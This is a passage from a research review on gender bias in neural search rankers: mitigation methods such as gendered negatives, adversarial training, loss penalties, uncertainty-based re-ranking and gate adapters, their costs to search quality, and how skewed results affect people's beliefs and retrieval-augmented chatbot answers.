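Language models can now replace people in producing training data by writing queries for existing passages or judging which passages are relevant. In the 2022 study, an early example of this, Seyedsalehi and colleagues used a model called DocT5 to write five queries for every passage in MS MARCO. Queries produced this way cover the same subjects as the collection, so if more passages are about men, more of the queries will be too. The researchers avoided this by choosing only the queries they needed to balance the groups.

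When a model judges relevance, its own gender associations may affect the labels. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, warn more generally that systems trained on biased output can entrench the bias. Before using a model's ratings to train a ranker, a developer could repeat the experiment by Krieg and colleagues with the model, asking it to rate the male and female versions of the same documents, including poor answers. Unlike the original experiment, this one could cheaply cover all 118 queries in *Grep-BiasIR*, enough to show whether the model also rates the male versions of poor answers higher.

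## Can the skew be reduced without making search worse?

The skew can be reduced up to a point without making search worse, if reducing it means returning fewer gendered passages. On the 215 fairness-sensitive queries, several methods remove a third or more of the one-sided results with little measurable loss of search quality, but quality drops when they remove more. Most of these methods move passages about either gender down the list, which doesn't give women and men equal space and can leave the remaining results leaning further toward men. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on small models of BERT's generation.

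Engineers can intervene in the training examples, in the objective that training optimises, in the finished list, or inside the model while it runs.

### More gendered negatives

The simplest remedy changes only the training examples. Bigdeli and colleagues replaced random negatives (wrong answers) with gendered ones. Gendered wording then occurred mostly in negatives, so training lowered the scores of passages that contained it.

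Using BERT-Base, the researchers varied the share of gendered passages among the 20 negatives from 0 to 100% and settled on 60%, or 12 passages. Search quality fell as the share rose, and the drop became statistically significant above 60%. With too many gendered negatives, the ranker learns to avoid gendered passages instead of irrelevant ones. At 60%, the MRR on MS MARCO's standard development queries was 0.358, compared with 0.369 for ordinary training.

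That is a loss of only 3%, but on the 1,765 non-gendered queries the three encoders Bigdeli and colleagues tested lost between 6.5% and 7.6%. On the 215 fairness-sensitive queries, BERT-Base gained slightly (0.223 to 0.227) and ELECTRA lost 9%. Their conclusion that the method maintains search quality somewhat overstates these results. However, balance clearly improved on the 215 queries, where NFaiRR rose from 0.878 to 0.955 for BERT-Base.

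Seyedsalehi (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, changed the order of the training examples. Training starts with neutral examples and gradually adds gendered ones, so the ranker learns what makes a passage relevant before it sees much gendered text.

### Adversarial training

Rekabsaz and colleagues developed AdvBert, which is designed to remove gender information from the vector that a cross-encoder uses for scoring. It adds a small classifier that predicts from this vector whether the text contains an imbalance of gendered words. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains that information, which could affect the score.

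Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which it finds by calculating a gradient. AdvBert's classifier learns in this way and gets better at detecting gendered text. But before the classifier's gradient reaches the encoder, a step called gradient reversal multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the classifier worse. At the same time, the gradient from the relevance score pushes them toward better rankings. If $L_{\text{rel}}$ is the relevance error and $L_{\text{gen}}$ the classifier's error, an encoder weight $\theta$ changes by:

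$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{rel}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{gen}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the two gradients for some weight are −0.3 and −0.5, so that raising the weight would help both the ranking and the classifier. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the weight still rises, but only a third as much as in ordinary training. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the weight falls. The encoder then loses some accuracy in exchange for hiding more about gender. Weights that serve both purposes are the reason that the method can harm search.

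The method also needs balanced training data. About 79% of the training pairs have no imbalance of gendered words, so a classifier could be right 79% of the time by always answering "not gendered", without using the vector at all. Reversing its gradient would then give the encoder no useful training signal. Rekabsaz and colleagues found this problem in pilot experiments and solved it by keeping all the gendered pairs and drawing an equal number of neutral ones at random, which leaves about 42% of the data.

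They started with an already trained BERT ranker and trained only the classifier until it could detect gendered text. Then they trained the ranker and classifier together with the reversed gradient. They saved the four-layer model at 20 points during training for each of four values of $\lambda$, giving 80 versions to choose from. The table compares two of them with the original model on the 215 queries.

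| Ranker | NFaiRR | nDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| BERT, four layers | 0.854 | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| AdvBert, balance and quality weighted equally | 0.900 | 0.258 | 0.215 |
| AdvBert, best balance | 0.931 | 0.197 | 0.160 |

The most balanced version cuts the number of one-sided results per list of ten from about 1.5 to 0.7, but nDCG falls by 22%. The milder version cuts the number to 1.0 with no significant loss in any measure of search quality. Even the most balanced version finds relevant passages more reliably than BM25, so an engineer replacing keyword search could improve both balance and quality.

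With only 215 queries, a real loss in search quality may not be statistically significant. The two-layer version of AdvBert lowered nDCG by 9%, from 0.211 to 0.193, and even that drop was not significant. The milder four-layer version is more convincing because its nDCG rose slightly. However, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023) found in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* that AdvBert's results were highly unpredictable as $\lambda$ changed, so an engineer has to train and test many versions to find a good one.

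### Penalties in the training objective

A more direct approach adds a penalty for gendered passages to the error that training minimises. Rankers often learn from pairs of passages, and the error is zero once the relevant passage scores higher than the irrelevant one by a fixed margin $m$. SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, made the margin larger when the irrelevant passage is gendered:

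$$L=\max\left(0,\;m-s(q,d^+)+s(q,d^-)+b(d^-)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the ranker's score, $d^+$ is the relevant passage, $d^-$ is the irrelevant one, and $b(d^-)$ measures how gendered the irrelevant passage is. Suppose the margin is 1, the relevant passage scores 3.0, and the irrelevant one scores 1.8. The gap of 1.2 exceeds the margin, so ordinary training would not adjust these scores. If the irrelevant passage has a bias of 0.5, the required gap becomes 1.5, and training pushes that passage's score further down.

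The penalty excludes relevant passages because most queries have only one passage marked as relevant. If that passage contains "he", penalising it would remove the ranker's only example of relevance for that query.

Across five encoders, MRR on the 1,765 queries changed by between −4% and +3%, so the method had little effect on search quality. It also did little to reduce the skew, since Boolean ARaB for the top ten fell by only 1% to 14%. Some percentage reductions on the 215 queries were larger, but the starting values were tiny. For the four-layer BERT, a 94% reduction was a change from 0.008 to 0.000, or about one male-only result in every 12 lists. Under the same assumptions as in earlier sections, the standard error of a ranker's average on 215 queries is about 0.024, so the original lean was indistinguishable from zero.

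In a later manuscript, *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri compared six ways of penalising gendered passages or rewarding neutral ones. The best compromise came from penalising gendered *relevant* passages, which the 2022 paper had avoided. On the 215 queries, this raised the four-layer BERT's NFaiRR by 8% and its MRR by 11%. Rewarding neutral irrelevant passages raised NFaiRR by 11% but lowered MRR by 16%.

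A remedy that makes search 11% better sounds too good, and the starting point probably explains it. The unmodified ranker had an MRR of 0.18, so the improved one had about 0.20, roughly what the same encoder scored in the 2022 paper without any penalty. The gain may only make up for a weakly trained baseline. (The manuscript also defines a document's bias as its female score minus its male score. Taken literally, the penalty would fall on passages about women and reward those about men. The surrounding text makes clear that the researchers meant the size of the imbalance, so anyone reusing the formula should take the absolute value.)

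Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization*, applied a penalty to whole lists instead of pairs. Their method builds on *CODER* (2021), a framework for training a bi-encoder on many candidate documents at once. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, give the formula as:

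$$L=D_{\text{KL}}\left(\phi(y)\,\|\,\phi(s)\right)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\phi(s)\,\|\,\phi(\omega)\right)$$

The function $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of shares differ. The first term pulls the scores $s$ toward the relevance labels $y$, and the second pulls them toward the documents' neutrality scores $\omega$. For three documents with neutralities of 0, 1 and 0.5, the second term's target shares are 19%, 51% and 31%, whatever the documents are about. A large $\lambda$ therefore trains the model to rank documents by neutrality regardless of the query.

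Masoudian and colleagues retrained DistilBERT with this penalty at several strengths. With $\lambda$ at 0, the MRR was 0.234 and NFaiRR was 0.904. At 5 they were 0.183 and 0.943, and at 20 they were 0.079 and 0.972. The highest setting reduced search quality, as measured by MRR, by two thirds.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, instead wanted a bi-encoder to be as good at finding male-leaning correct answers as female-leaning ones. For each query in a training batch, they calculated how well the correct passage did against its competitors. They then penalised the difference between the averages for male-leaning and female-leaning correct passages. If male-leaning answers beat 90% of their competitors and female-leaning ones beat 85%, the penalty would be meant to close that five-point gap without pushing either kind down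 in general.

The results are mixed. With the four-layer BERT and the better of two penalties, the gap fell from 0.043 to 0.000, but nDCG fell by 11% and the male lean of the top ten results barely changed (0.011 to 0.012). With the same penalty, a two-layer BERT kept its search quality, but its gap was only 0.005 before the penalty. The other penalty raised the two-layer model's gap to 0.034 and cut its MRR by almost a third. The test had only 126 queries, too few to settle whether the method works.

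### Re-ordering the finished list

Heuss and colleagues leave the ranker unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. They treat each score as an estimate with a margin of error, and let neutral passages rank above gendered ones where the order is uncertain.

Most rankers give each passage a single score without a margin of error. Heuss and colleagues get one using Laplace approximation, which estimates how much the weights of the model's last layer could vary and still fit the data. They draw many versions of that layer, score each passage with every version, and calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its scores. A fully neutral passage gets a new score of $\mu+\alpha\sigma$, and any other passage gets $\mu-\alpha\sigma$. Passages within each group keep their original order.

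Suppose a gendered passage scores 2.0 and a neutral one 1.6, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 1, the gendered passage falls to 1.7 and the neutral one rises to 1.8, so the neutral passage now ranks higher. If both standard deviations were 0.1, the scores would be 1.9 and 1.7, and the order would stay the same.

On the 215 queries, setting $\alpha$ to 2.5 raised the four-layer BERT's NFaiRR from 0.858 to 0.938, while nDCG for the top ten fell only from 0.26 to 0.25. This version of NFaiRR weights each position by 1 divided by its rank, so the figures aren't comparable with AdvBert's published ones. The adjustment requires no retraining and takes 0.014 seconds per query.

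The study also tested other remedies on the same measure, allowing nDCG for the top 100 to fall from 0.32 to no lower than 0.31. Within that limit, neutrality regularisation reached an NFaiRR of 0.920, and two other ways of re-ordering lists reached 0.906 and 0.898. AdvBert reached 0.91, but its nDCG was 0.26, below the limit. Its $\lambda$ was 2.0, well above the 0.1 to 0.8 that its developers had used, so this result may not show the best AdvBert can do.

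The uncertainty estimates may contribute little. With $\alpha$ at 2.5, two passages with equal standard deviations can swap places even when their scores are almost five standard deviations apart. If the estimates were accurate and the errors independent, the lower passage would deserve the higher place in only about one such case in 5,000. The true uncertainty is probably larger than estimated, because the method considers only the last layer. But when Heuss and colleagues replaced the individual standard deviations with one constant, the results for the top ten were only slightly worse. Most of the benefit in the top ten therefore seems to come from giving every neutral passage a bonus.

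### Adjusting the model during a search

Most of the remedies that change training fix the strength of the correction in advance. Masoudian and colleagues instead built a removable component with a dial. They add a small network, called a gate adapter, after each layer of the encoder. It multiplies every number in the layer's output by a gate value between 0 and 1:

$$g=1-\frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^{v}}$$

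The adapter learns to calculate $v$ from the layer's output, and the engineer sets $\omega$ between 0 and 1. (This $\omega$ is unrelated to the neutrality score.) When $\omega$ is 0, every gate value is 1, so the model behaves as if the adapter weren't there. If $v$ is −2, the gate lets through 57% of the number at $\omega = 0.4$ and 12% at $\omega = 1$. If $v$ is 2, it lets through 94% and 88%, respectively. The adapter can therefore suppress some parts of the vector and leave others almost intact.

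One study trained an adjustable adapter once with strong neutrality regularisation, keeping the rest of DistilBERT fixed. Raising the adapter's setting from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1 increased NFaiRR from 0.903 to 0.917, 0.942 and 0.970, but reduced MRR from 0.234 to 0.227, 0.208 and 0.168. At the highest setting, MRR was 28% lower than at 0, though still more than twice that of a DistilBERT retrained to reach similar balance.

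Adjustable bias reduction also lets a search engine treat queries differently. Masoudian and colleagues contrast "how to become CEO?", where gender information should play no part, with "earliest pregnancy symptoms", where it is useful. But the engine would need a reliable way to tell such queries apart.

Afzali and colleagues can adjust their Backpack ranker without training anything extra. The model represents each word as a mix of fixed vectors, each capturing a different "sense", or aspect of how people use the word. To find the senses that carry gender, they compared the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she" within each sense. A sense separates the genders if the two vectors point in opposite directions. They then halved the weight of the two most gender-sensitive senses for every word in the text.

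The male skew in the top ten results fell by about a sixth, while search quality fell by 2% to 3%. Boolean RaB fell from 0.047 to 0.039, which reduces the male surplus by about one result in every 12 lists. The version of RaB that counts repeated words fell from 0.064 to 0.053. MRR fell from 0.334 to 0.325 and nDCG from 0.402 to 0.395. The skew fell at all four cut-offs, but the study reports no significance tests.

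Chen and colleagues tried steering a model's vectors as it runs, but nobody has measured how this affects search quality.

### The results together

The next table shows how each remedy changed its own starting model. The queries are the 215 fairness-sensitive ones unless the table says otherwise.

| Remedy | Encoder | Change in balance or lean | Change in search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered negatives | BERT-Base | NFaiRR 0.878 to 0.955 | MRR 0.223 to 0.227 |
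| AdvBert, milder | BERT, four layers | NFaiRR 0.854 to 0.900 | nDCG 0.252 to 0.258 |
| AdvBert, best balance | BERT, four layers | NFaiRR 0.854 to 0.931 | nDCG 0.252 to 0.197 |
| Larger margin for gendered passages | BERT, four layers | Boolean ARaB 0.008 to 0.000 | MRR 0.203 to 0.188 |
| Neutrality regularisation, $\lambda$ = 5 | DistilBERT | NFaiRR 0.904 to 0.943 | MRR 0.234 to 0.183 |
| In-batch balancing (126 queries) | BERT, four layers | RaB 0.011 to 0.012 | MRR 0.205 to 0.193 |
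| Re-ordering by uncertainty, $\alpha$ = 2.5 | BERT, four layers | NFaiRR (1/rank weights) 0.858 to 0.938 | nDCG 0.26 to 0.25 |
| Gate adapter, dial at 0.8 | DistilBERT | NFaiRR 0.903 to 0.942 | MRR 0.234 to 0.208 |
| Backpack, two senses halved (1,765 queries) | Backpack | Boolean RaB 0.047 to 0.039 | MRR 0.334 to 0.325 (development queries) |

The table can't show which remedy is best, because the measures, background sets and starting models differ. Starting values differ even for the same measure and what should be the same model. On the 215 queries, the four-layer BERT has a Boolean ARaB of 0.008 in the 2022 paper by SeyedSalehi and colleagues, 0.025 in the one by Bigdeli and colleagues, and about 0.13 in the later manuscript. These values vary by a factor of about 16, so a percentage reduction means little.

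Direct comparisons within one study are more reliable but can still mislead. Bigdeli and colleagues report better balance and higher MRR for their gendered negatives than for AdvBert. But the AdvBert model they used had lost 26% of its MRR, the same loss as the best-balanced version in the original AdvBert paper. They didn't compare their method with the milder version, which loses almost no MRR.

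### Fewer gendered results, but not equal ones

NFaiRR rises whenever a neutral passage replaces a gendered one, so a ranker can get a nearly perfect score by moving everything about women and men off the first page. For example, Heuss and colleagues' rule demotes every passage that isn't fully neutral, so it treats a passage with six female words and four male ones no better than one with ten male words.

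This kind of demotion can affect women more than men. With gendered negatives, the rise in BERT-Base's NFaiRR on the 1,765 queries corresponds to a drop from 2.2 one-sided results per list to 1.3. But Boolean ARaB fell by only a tenth, so the male surplus was still about 0.9 results per list. If every one-sided result is about either men or women, results about men fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.1 and results about women from 0.6 to 0.2. The ratio of results about men to results about women would then have risen from two and a half to nearly five. The exact numbers are unreliable because the two measures use different word lists and position weights, but one-sided results fell by about 40% and the male surplus by only 10%, so the remaining one-sided results were probably more skewed toward men.

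Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a fair list should avoid gender or show women and men equally. TExFAIR would help measure how equally a list shows them, but none of these studies reports it. Li and colleagues come closest to aiming at equal treatment, and their method is among the least successful.

The studies also evaluate their rankers with much the same word lists that they use to train or adjust them. A ranker could therefore learn to avoid "he" and the listed first names but still return many passages that readers see as about men. None of these studies checked its debiased search results against human labels.

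AdvBert may also be removing more than gender. In the pilot study by Rekabsaz and colleagues, deleting gendered words from queries and passages did not make the results more balanced, but AdvBert did, so it probably affects other features of gendered passages. Its classifier learns to detect texts with an imbalance of gendered words and can use any clue, including the style of a biography or a personal story. Hiding those clues would make the ranker less likely to favor passages about individual people, whether or not they contain a stereotype. This could be tested by checking whether AdvBert also demotes biographies written without gendered words.

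### Good answers that drop out

The governor passage from the first section is an example of demotion. BERT ranked it second and AdvBert ranked it eighth, so a reader who looks only at the first few results will no longer see it.

A similar loss seems to happen more generally. Moving the marked passages to the top of the list raised NFaiRR on the 215 queries for the rankers without debiasing, but lowered it by 0.014 for the four-layer AdvBert with the best balance. This AdvBert's results are therefore more neutral than the answers people chose. Once a ranker's NFaiRR exceeds that of those answers, roughly 0.88, raising it further probably means ranking some good answers lower.

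A shuffled list scores 0.948 on the same measure, which gives a second reference point. AdvBert scores below that. A remedy that scores well above it, as some do on their own versions of the measure, is probably avoiding passages that mention gender rather than ignoring gender.

The published losses in search quality may overstate the harm to users. If a ranker replaces a passage that says "he" and was marked as relevant with an equally good neutral one that nobody marked, its MRR falls but the reader loses nothing. On the 30 TREC queries, where judges marked many more passages, the AdvBert version with the best balance lost 5% of its nDCG, compared with 22% on MS MARCO. The comparison isn't decisive, because the TREC result lists had little gendered content to remove. Asking people to judge the top results before and after debiasing would show how much quality is actually lost.

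### Remedies for current models

None of the studies in this section tested its remedy on the embedding models that now lead the benchmarks. The largest ranker tested was the Backpack, with 170 million parameters, while the models in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé study had about seven billion. The later manuscript by Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, which cites a page accessed in September 2025, uses only the four-layer BERT and a small version of ELECTRA. Researchers working on retrieval for chatbots have adjusted a newer bi-encoder, as the next section describes.

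Some of the remedies would be easier to apply to other models than others. Gendered negatives and penalties require retraining, and a gate adapter requires access to the model's layers, so a company that rents a commercial embedding model and receives only the vectors can't use them. Reweighting senses works only in a Backpack model. Re-ordering needs only a score and a label for each document, and a constant bonus for neutral passages did nearly as well in the top ten as one based on uncertainty. An engineer could try this with any current model, although errors in the labels would affect the results and the bonus would not balance women against men.

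## Do skewed results change what people believe and what chatbots answer?

Skewed image results can change what people believe about jobs, although the effect is small when people already know the job. The evidence for text is weaker, and in the one experiment that compared the two, searching for text about jobs had no measurable effect on people's beliefs. Chatbots that search before they answer are affected more strongly. In one study, the gender lean of their answers closely matched that of the documents they received. These findings all come from prepared questions and tasks. None of the researchers changed the gender balance of a working text search engine and followed its users.

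### Images of people at work

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with US employment statistics. It estimated that women would make up about 45% of the people pictured for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men.

They then tested whether the gender mix in images affects beliefs. Workers on Mechanical Turk estimated the percentage of women in an occupation. Two weeks later, the workers saw eight images for the same occupation, with the number of women set by the researchers, and estimated again. The first estimates were good, accounting for 72% of the real variation between occupations. The second estimates mostly repeated the first, and the images had a weight of about 7%.

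If that weight applies evenly, replacing eight images of men with eight images of women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, and going from 20% women to 50% would raise it by about 2. Kay and colleagues also describe the result as a shift of about 7%, and *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later study of image search, repeats that wording. But a shift that large would require changing the images from all men to all women.

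Effects are larger for jobs that people know nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 people in the United States images for four obscure jobs, such as peruker (a wig maker). For some jobs the images had nine men for every woman, and for others equal numbers. Before seeing the images, most participants thought a man was more likely to do each job. Afterward, they said a woman was more likely in 58% of answers for the equal images, compared with 31% for the mostly male images. When participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for each job, they picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often if they had seen the equal images.

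Most of this difference came from the images with equal numbers of women and men, as the mostly male ones barely changed people's assumptions. In a second experiment with 137 people, mostly male images did make beliefs significantly more male, and images with 70% women made them more female.

These effects are large, but the task made them more likely. Someone who has never heard of a peruker can base their answer on little except the images. The question also allowed only two answers, so a person whose estimate moved from 49% women to 51% would have switched answers. Participants also made the hiring decision only minutes after seeing the images, and it was hypothetical.

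### Text compared with images

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared the effects of searching for images and text. In a nationally representative US sample, 423 people completed the task. One group used Google to find images of 22 occupations, and another used Google News to find text describing them. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same ratings.

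The researchers compared the strength of the associations, ignoring their direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. The text and control groups differed by 0.001, which was not significant (P = 0.56). The gap was much larger for some occupations. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the image group rated it at −0.62.

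The result for text doesn't prove that text has no effect. Guilbeault and colleagues ran an equivalence test to see how large an effect they could rule out. For text, they could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, which is nearly twice the average effect of the images. Still, the estimate for text is close to zero, and results were similar in an extra group that used Google's general search bar instead of Google News.

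A likely reason for the difference is that a photograph of a doctor nearly always shows a man or a woman, while a sentence about a doctor can leave gender out. The descriptions that people in the text group found were much less gendered than the images. The experiment therefore compared ordinary text with ordinary images, not male-leaning text with balanced text, which would be the relevant test for a neural ranker.

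Weak evidence suggests that gendered text might matter when people do see it. People who found gendered images reported gender associations that averaged 0.41, and those who found gendered text about the same occupations averaged 0.35. But participants chose their own descriptions. Someone who already thinks of nurses as women may pick a text that says "she", so these averages can't show how the text itself affected people's associations.

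The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. After three days, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments, only the image group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because such tests are less reliable than direct ratings.

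The skews in these experiments are far larger than the difference between neural rankers and keyword search. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared sets of ten images containing eight more men than women with evenly split sets. Replacing BM25 with BERT adds, on average, at most about 0.2 male-only results to a list of ten. If the effect on hiring choices shrank in proportion, it would fall from 24 percentage points to about half a point, even if text influenced people as much as images do. That average could hide larger effects, because some queries return much more skewed results than others and people run many searches.

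### How people word their queries

Stereotypes also show in the queries people type. For *Show me a "Male Nurse"!* (2023), Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues gave people the male, female or neutral version of documents from *Grep-BiasIR* and asked for a query that would bring each one to the top of the search results. People wrote queries such as "how to be a female ceo" for an article on how some women become CEOs, but often wrote something like "becoming a CEO" for the male version.

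The main study had 400 participants in the United Kingdom. Its main result comes from the 214 who had not first read a text about gender bias. Queries named the gender 86% of the time when the document went against the stereotype, compared with 43% when it fitted the stereotype.

| Documents | Queries naming the gender, against the stereotype | Queries naming the gender, fitting the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
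| Stereotypically female topics | 87% | 52% |
| Stereotypically male topics | 84% | 34% |

The gap would probably be smaller for other documents, because Kopeinik and colleagues kept only the eight that had produced the clearest differences in a pilot study. The pilot used 15 documents and 224 people in the United States, and its figures were 81% and 62%.

It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects prejudice. A searcher who expects "nurse" to bring up pages about women has a practical reason to add "male". The researchers doubt that adding the gender is merely a search skill, because people who were less confident at searching did it more often for documents that contradicted the stereotype. But that correlation was only −0.145, and confidence was not significantly related to the gap itself.

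A warning about bias didn't reduce the average gap. The other 186 participants first read a text explaining that search engines can reflect stereotypes, and their average was also 0.43. The gap fell slightly among men, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and rose among women.

When the document was neutral, fewer than 2% of queries mentioned gender. People therefore seem to specify a gender mainly when they want results about that gender. For other queries, the gender balance of the results depends on the ranker.

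### From results to beliefs and back

Several of these researchers suspect a feedback loop. An unequal society produces unequal text and images, which search engines show to users. The results shape users' beliefs, which affect what users type, click on and do, including whom they hire. The search engine then learns from the clicks and shows more of the same.

There is some evidence that gender inequality in a society skews its search results. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries, and later of 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality. Inequality accounted for 22% of the variation between countries in the first test and 25% in the second. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it.

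The image experiments support the claim that search results affect beliefs. Kay and colleagues also found evidence that stereotypes affect which results people choose. They asked participants to pick one of eight images to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. Participants tended to pick images of the gender that is more common in the occupation, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive the people in the images looked. For an occupation that is 90% one gender, the published coefficients imply that an image of that gender had roughly twice the odds of being picked. Participants also rated sets of results higher when they matched the stereotype.

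If people click more often on stereotypical images, a search engine that learns from clicks will favor those images. It is much less certain that people prefer stereotypical text. Krieg and colleagues asked people to rate male and female versions of the same documents and found no significant preference for the stereotypical version.

The last step in the loop is the effect of clicks on later rankings. In a Stanford University article (2024), Guilbeault says that when people click on images of female nurses, similar images become more likely to appear in later searches. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it, and no one followed the same users and search engine through the whole loop.

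Users can also correct skewed results themselves by adding a gender to their first query, such as changing "olympic 2021 soccer results" to ask for women's soccer. *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation* (Raj, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) studied these searches. The change fixes the results only for that person, and only if they notice that something is missing. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognize gender-biased image results.

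### When a chatbot does the searching

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever finds documents that match the user's question, and the system puts them into a language model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer using both the documents and what it learned in training. The retriever can be the same kind of bi-encoder that a search engine uses.

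A skewed retriever may matter more when it supplies a chatbot than when it produces a page of search results. A search user can skip the first of ten links, but someone who asks a chatbot for a famous athlete and gets one name sees no alternatives.

Kim and colleagues tested how a retriever's gender bias affects language models' answers. They used the 145 questions on which GTE-base's top document had favored men by 25 percentage points. For each question, they asked six models for one name, both with that document and with no document. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model named a man than a woman.

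| Language model | Without a document | With the top document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 66 |

Retrieval made little difference to the models' lean. With 145 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so even the largest change, 10 points for the smallest Llama, could be due to chance. These results don't establish that the models ignored the documents.

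They didn't. Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base in many ways to produce retrievers with different leans. They connected 20 of these to each language model and found that the lean of the answers changed in a straight line with the lean of the documents:

$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\epsilon$$

Here $R_b$ is the lean of the answers, $E_b$ is the lean of the retrieved documents and $L_b$ is the language model's lean without documents. The sensitivity $s$ would be 0 if the documents' lean had no effect on the answers, and 1 if a one-point change in the documents' lean changed the answers' lean by one point. The last term, $\epsilon$, covers everything else, such as the effect of documents that don't answer the question.

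Two points on each line give a rough estimate of $s$. With the original retriever, the documents favored men by 25 points and the largest Llama's answers favored men by 64. Its answers were balanced when the documents favored *women* by 32 points. A 57-point shift in the documents therefore shifted the answers by 64 points, a sensitivity of about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for the 8B model and 0.95 for the 70B model.

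These estimates also explain the results in the table. If the lines hold, the three Llama models would favor men by 32 to 37 points when given balanced documents, compared with 52 to 61 points without documents. Giving a model a document weakens its own bias, but the retriever's bias toward men adds back about as much. A balanced retriever would therefore make the answers fairer than using no retriever, though still far from even.

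### Several documents at once

Kim and colleagues gave each model a single document, while chatbots usually get several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, controlled how often the document at each position came from a collection about women or one about men. They then asked four open language models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted the question. The lean of the answers was close to a weighted sum:

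$$R_b\approx\beta_0+\sum_{p=1}^{k}\beta_p\,E_b^{\,p}$$

$E_b^{\,p}$ is the gender lean of the documents at position $p$, $k$ is the number of documents, and $\beta_p$ measures how much that position affects the answers. If $\beta_1$ were 0.4, changing the documents at the first position from balanced to all male would move the answers 40 points toward men.

The weights differed between models and were negative at some positions. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. Across their tests of gender and political bias, the formula predicted the answers to new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings, so it is a useful approximation. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a refusal counts as zero bias, so a chatbot that never answered could look perfectly fair.

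Park and colleagues found a much weaker connection between the retrieved documents and the answers. Their questions also named a man and a woman who were both correct, but the system could answer "both". On only 4 of 9 topics, the answers favored the gender whose Wikipedia articles were more often among the five documents the model read. On a second dataset, the figure was 5 of 9, so both results were about what chance would produce.

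The two findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues varied the retriever's bias over a very wide range, used one document and had the model come up with a name. Park and colleagues compared small natural differences between topics, and their model was given both names. The average gap in its answers was 1.75 percentage points per topic, compared with more than 50 for the open questions. A strong skew in the documents can evidently change a chatbot's answers, but other influences can easily outweigh a slight one.

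### Whether retrieval makes chatbots less fair

Other studies test whether adding retrieval makes a language model less fair in general. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024), Wu and colleagues tested systems tuned for accuracy. According to Park and colleagues, they found bias in both the retrieved documents and the answers. Zhao and colleagues add that the bias came mainly from the retriever and the language model.

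*No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that retrieval can reduce fairness even when the documents are clean, so removing biased pages from the collection may not be enough. The size of the effect varied between models and kinds of unfairness, so the result isn't an estimate of the effect on gender bias. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often made small language models less fair, particularly those with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

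In Kim and colleagues' gender results, the effect of adding the document shows no pattern with model size. The male lean increased in the smallest and largest Llama models and decreased in the middle one, but all three changes could be due to chance. These results and the warnings about retrieval may both be right, because a fairness test can measure many things besides how often a model names a man.

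There is little evidence on current chatbots. Park and colleagues' main results come from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and Zhao and colleagues used only open models. Today's commercial chatbots may run several searches for one question and compare the results, which none of these experiments reproduces. Developers may also have trained these chatbots to offer a mix of names.

### Correcting the answer instead of the list

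Since answers follow the retrieved documents, an engineer can use the retriever to offset the language model's bias. Kim and colleagues did this by retraining GTE-base on 172 questions to favor documents about women over documents about men. To preserve its other abilities, they either retrained only the last few layers or averaged the new weights with the old ones. On standard search tests, the original retriever had an nDCG of 0.526 for the top result, and the versions that balanced the answers had between 0.519 and 0.528.

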